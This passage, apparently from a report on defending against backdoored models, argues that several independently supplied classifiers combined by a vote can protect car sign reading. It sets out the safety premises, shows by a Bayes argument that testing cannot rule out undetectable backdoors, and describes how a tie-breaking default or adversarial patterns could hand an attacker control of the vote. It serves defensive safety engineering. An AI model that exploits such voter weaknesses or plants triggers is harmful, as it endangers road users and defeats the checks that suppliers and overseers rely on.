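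Goldwasser and colleagues describe a stronger check for suppliers that only provide computing power. The supplier proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed training, and the random numbers come from the buyer or from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Such proofs take much more work than the training, and they are much harder to arrange when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise and not just its computers.

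### The premises of a safety claim

A carmaker might want to claim that its car will not act on the attacker's reading when a sign carries a trigger. For a two-of-three vote, the claim rests on these premises:

1. At most one of the three classifiers is compromised.
2. No shared dataset, base model, tool or service can compromise two of them.
3. The voter receives the right answers in time and combines them correctly.
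4. The car stays safe when the voter abstains.
5. Neither honest classifier gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

With more versions, the number of compromised ones has to stay below the number of votes that the voter requires.

Testing the classifiers on road signs cannot support the claim that at most one is compromised. Suppose a supplier has a 5% chance of delivering a backdoored model. If honest and backdoored models pass a test equally often, Bayes' rule gives

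$$\Pr[\text{backdoored}\mid\text{pass}]=\frac{0.05\,r}{0.05\,r+0.95\,r}=0.05$$

whatever the pass rate $r$. A million correctly read signs leave the risk where it was. A detector that works on cruder backdoors does provide evidence. If it misses 10% of backdoored models and passes 95% of honest ones, a pass lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.6%. But if half of the backdoors are undetectable and pass as often as honest models, the risk falls only to about 2.8%.

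Evidence of independence has to come from outside the model. The carmaker can point to separate ownership, restricted access to training systems, security audits and a random choice of suppliers. This evidence is about people and organisations, and it justifies a judgement rather than a measured probability. In its safety argument, the carmaker should state how many versions it assumes are compromised, so that anyone who thinks more are likely to be compromised can reject the claim.

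Evidence about shared components comes from the suppliers' answers and the ancestry tests. If the carmaker compiles the three classifiers itself, it can document that it used three different compilers. One unexplained dependency shared by two classifiers is enough to undermine the premise.

The voter is much easier to verify. The standard collection of German traffic signs has 43 kinds, so three classifiers can give $43^3=79{,}507$ combinations of answers. Counting a missing answer as a 44th possibility raises the total to 85,184, and a computer can test them all. Engineers also have to test late answers and confirm that all three classifiers saw the same picture.

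These tests would expose a convenient default like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment. When their three networks gave three different answers, the system used AlexNet's, although AlexNet was the least accurate. The default is harmless in an accuracy comparison, but in a car it would let an attacker who controlled AlexNet choose the system's answer whenever the other two networks disagreed.

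A safety argument needs evidence from driving that the car stays safe when the voter abstains. Gao and colleagues list a system that gives no output as a possible failure, in which the car may not respond to an important sign. The carmaker could remove the sign reading during simulator and track tests and check that the car slows down safely in traffic, in rain and on a motorway. If the voter requires all three classifiers to agree, a car will meet this situation several times a day, so its response has to be routinely safe.

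Accuracy tests can support the premise about honest mistakes, but only for the conditions tested. Suppose AlexNet is compromised. The other two networks made 36 dangerous misreadings between them on clean pictures, so their mistakes would give the attacker a second vote on at most 0.6% of pictures. After a standard adversarial attack, the number rose to 313, or up to 5.0% of pictures. The carmaker therefore has to say whether its claim covers an attacker who combines a trigger with an adversarial pattern.

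Law and standards don't specify how much independence is enough. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and calls for measures against data poisoning and tampered pretrained components where appropriate. It does not require several suppliers or explain how to show that they are independent. Cars mostly come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses redundancy and diversity as design options but sets no requirements.

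### What the redundancy costs

Three similar classifiers need about three times the computation of one. For language models, the cost depends on which models the buyer combines. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. The most accurate, Qwen 3.7 Plus, cost \$5.92 to run. Adding GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro would raise the total to \$22.41, nearly four times as much but still under a cent per question. A majority vote of all twelve models was no more accurate than the best model alone, scoring 88.0% against 88.3%.

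*The Universe of Universes* (2026) points out that when models run in parallel, the slowest one sets the delay. Methods that build up agreement step by step take longer. *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (2026) reports that such a system averaged 134 seconds on competition mathematics, compared with 22 seconds for one call to Claude Opus. A plain vote among traffic-sign classifiers needs only one round, but a car with a single chip may have to run them one after another, which leaves less time to brake unless the hardware is faster.

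The carmaker must repeat these checks with every update. If each of the three suppliers releases four new versions a year, it has twelve deliveries to check. A supplier may have changed its base model, labelling firm or compiler since the last version, so the carmaker can't rely on earlier answers about independence. It can run each new version alongside the old one without giving it a vote, and study their disagreements before switching. Updating one supplier's model at a time also limits a bad update to one of the three votes. If a supplier goes out of business, the system can accept an output only when the two remaining models agree, and must otherwise abstain, until the carmaker finds a replacement.

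The buyer also has to find second and third models that are good enough. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, the best single detector scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A majority vote of three that included this detector scored 0.560, and a unanimous vote scored 0.481. This loss of accuracy matters most during an attack on the best model. If the compromised sign classifier is EfficientNetB0, the car reads a stickered sign correctly only when AlexNet and VGG16 are both right. They are both right on between 91.5% and 94.2% of ordinary test pictures. Before relying on the vote, the carmaker should check that every pair of classifiers would be acceptable without the third.
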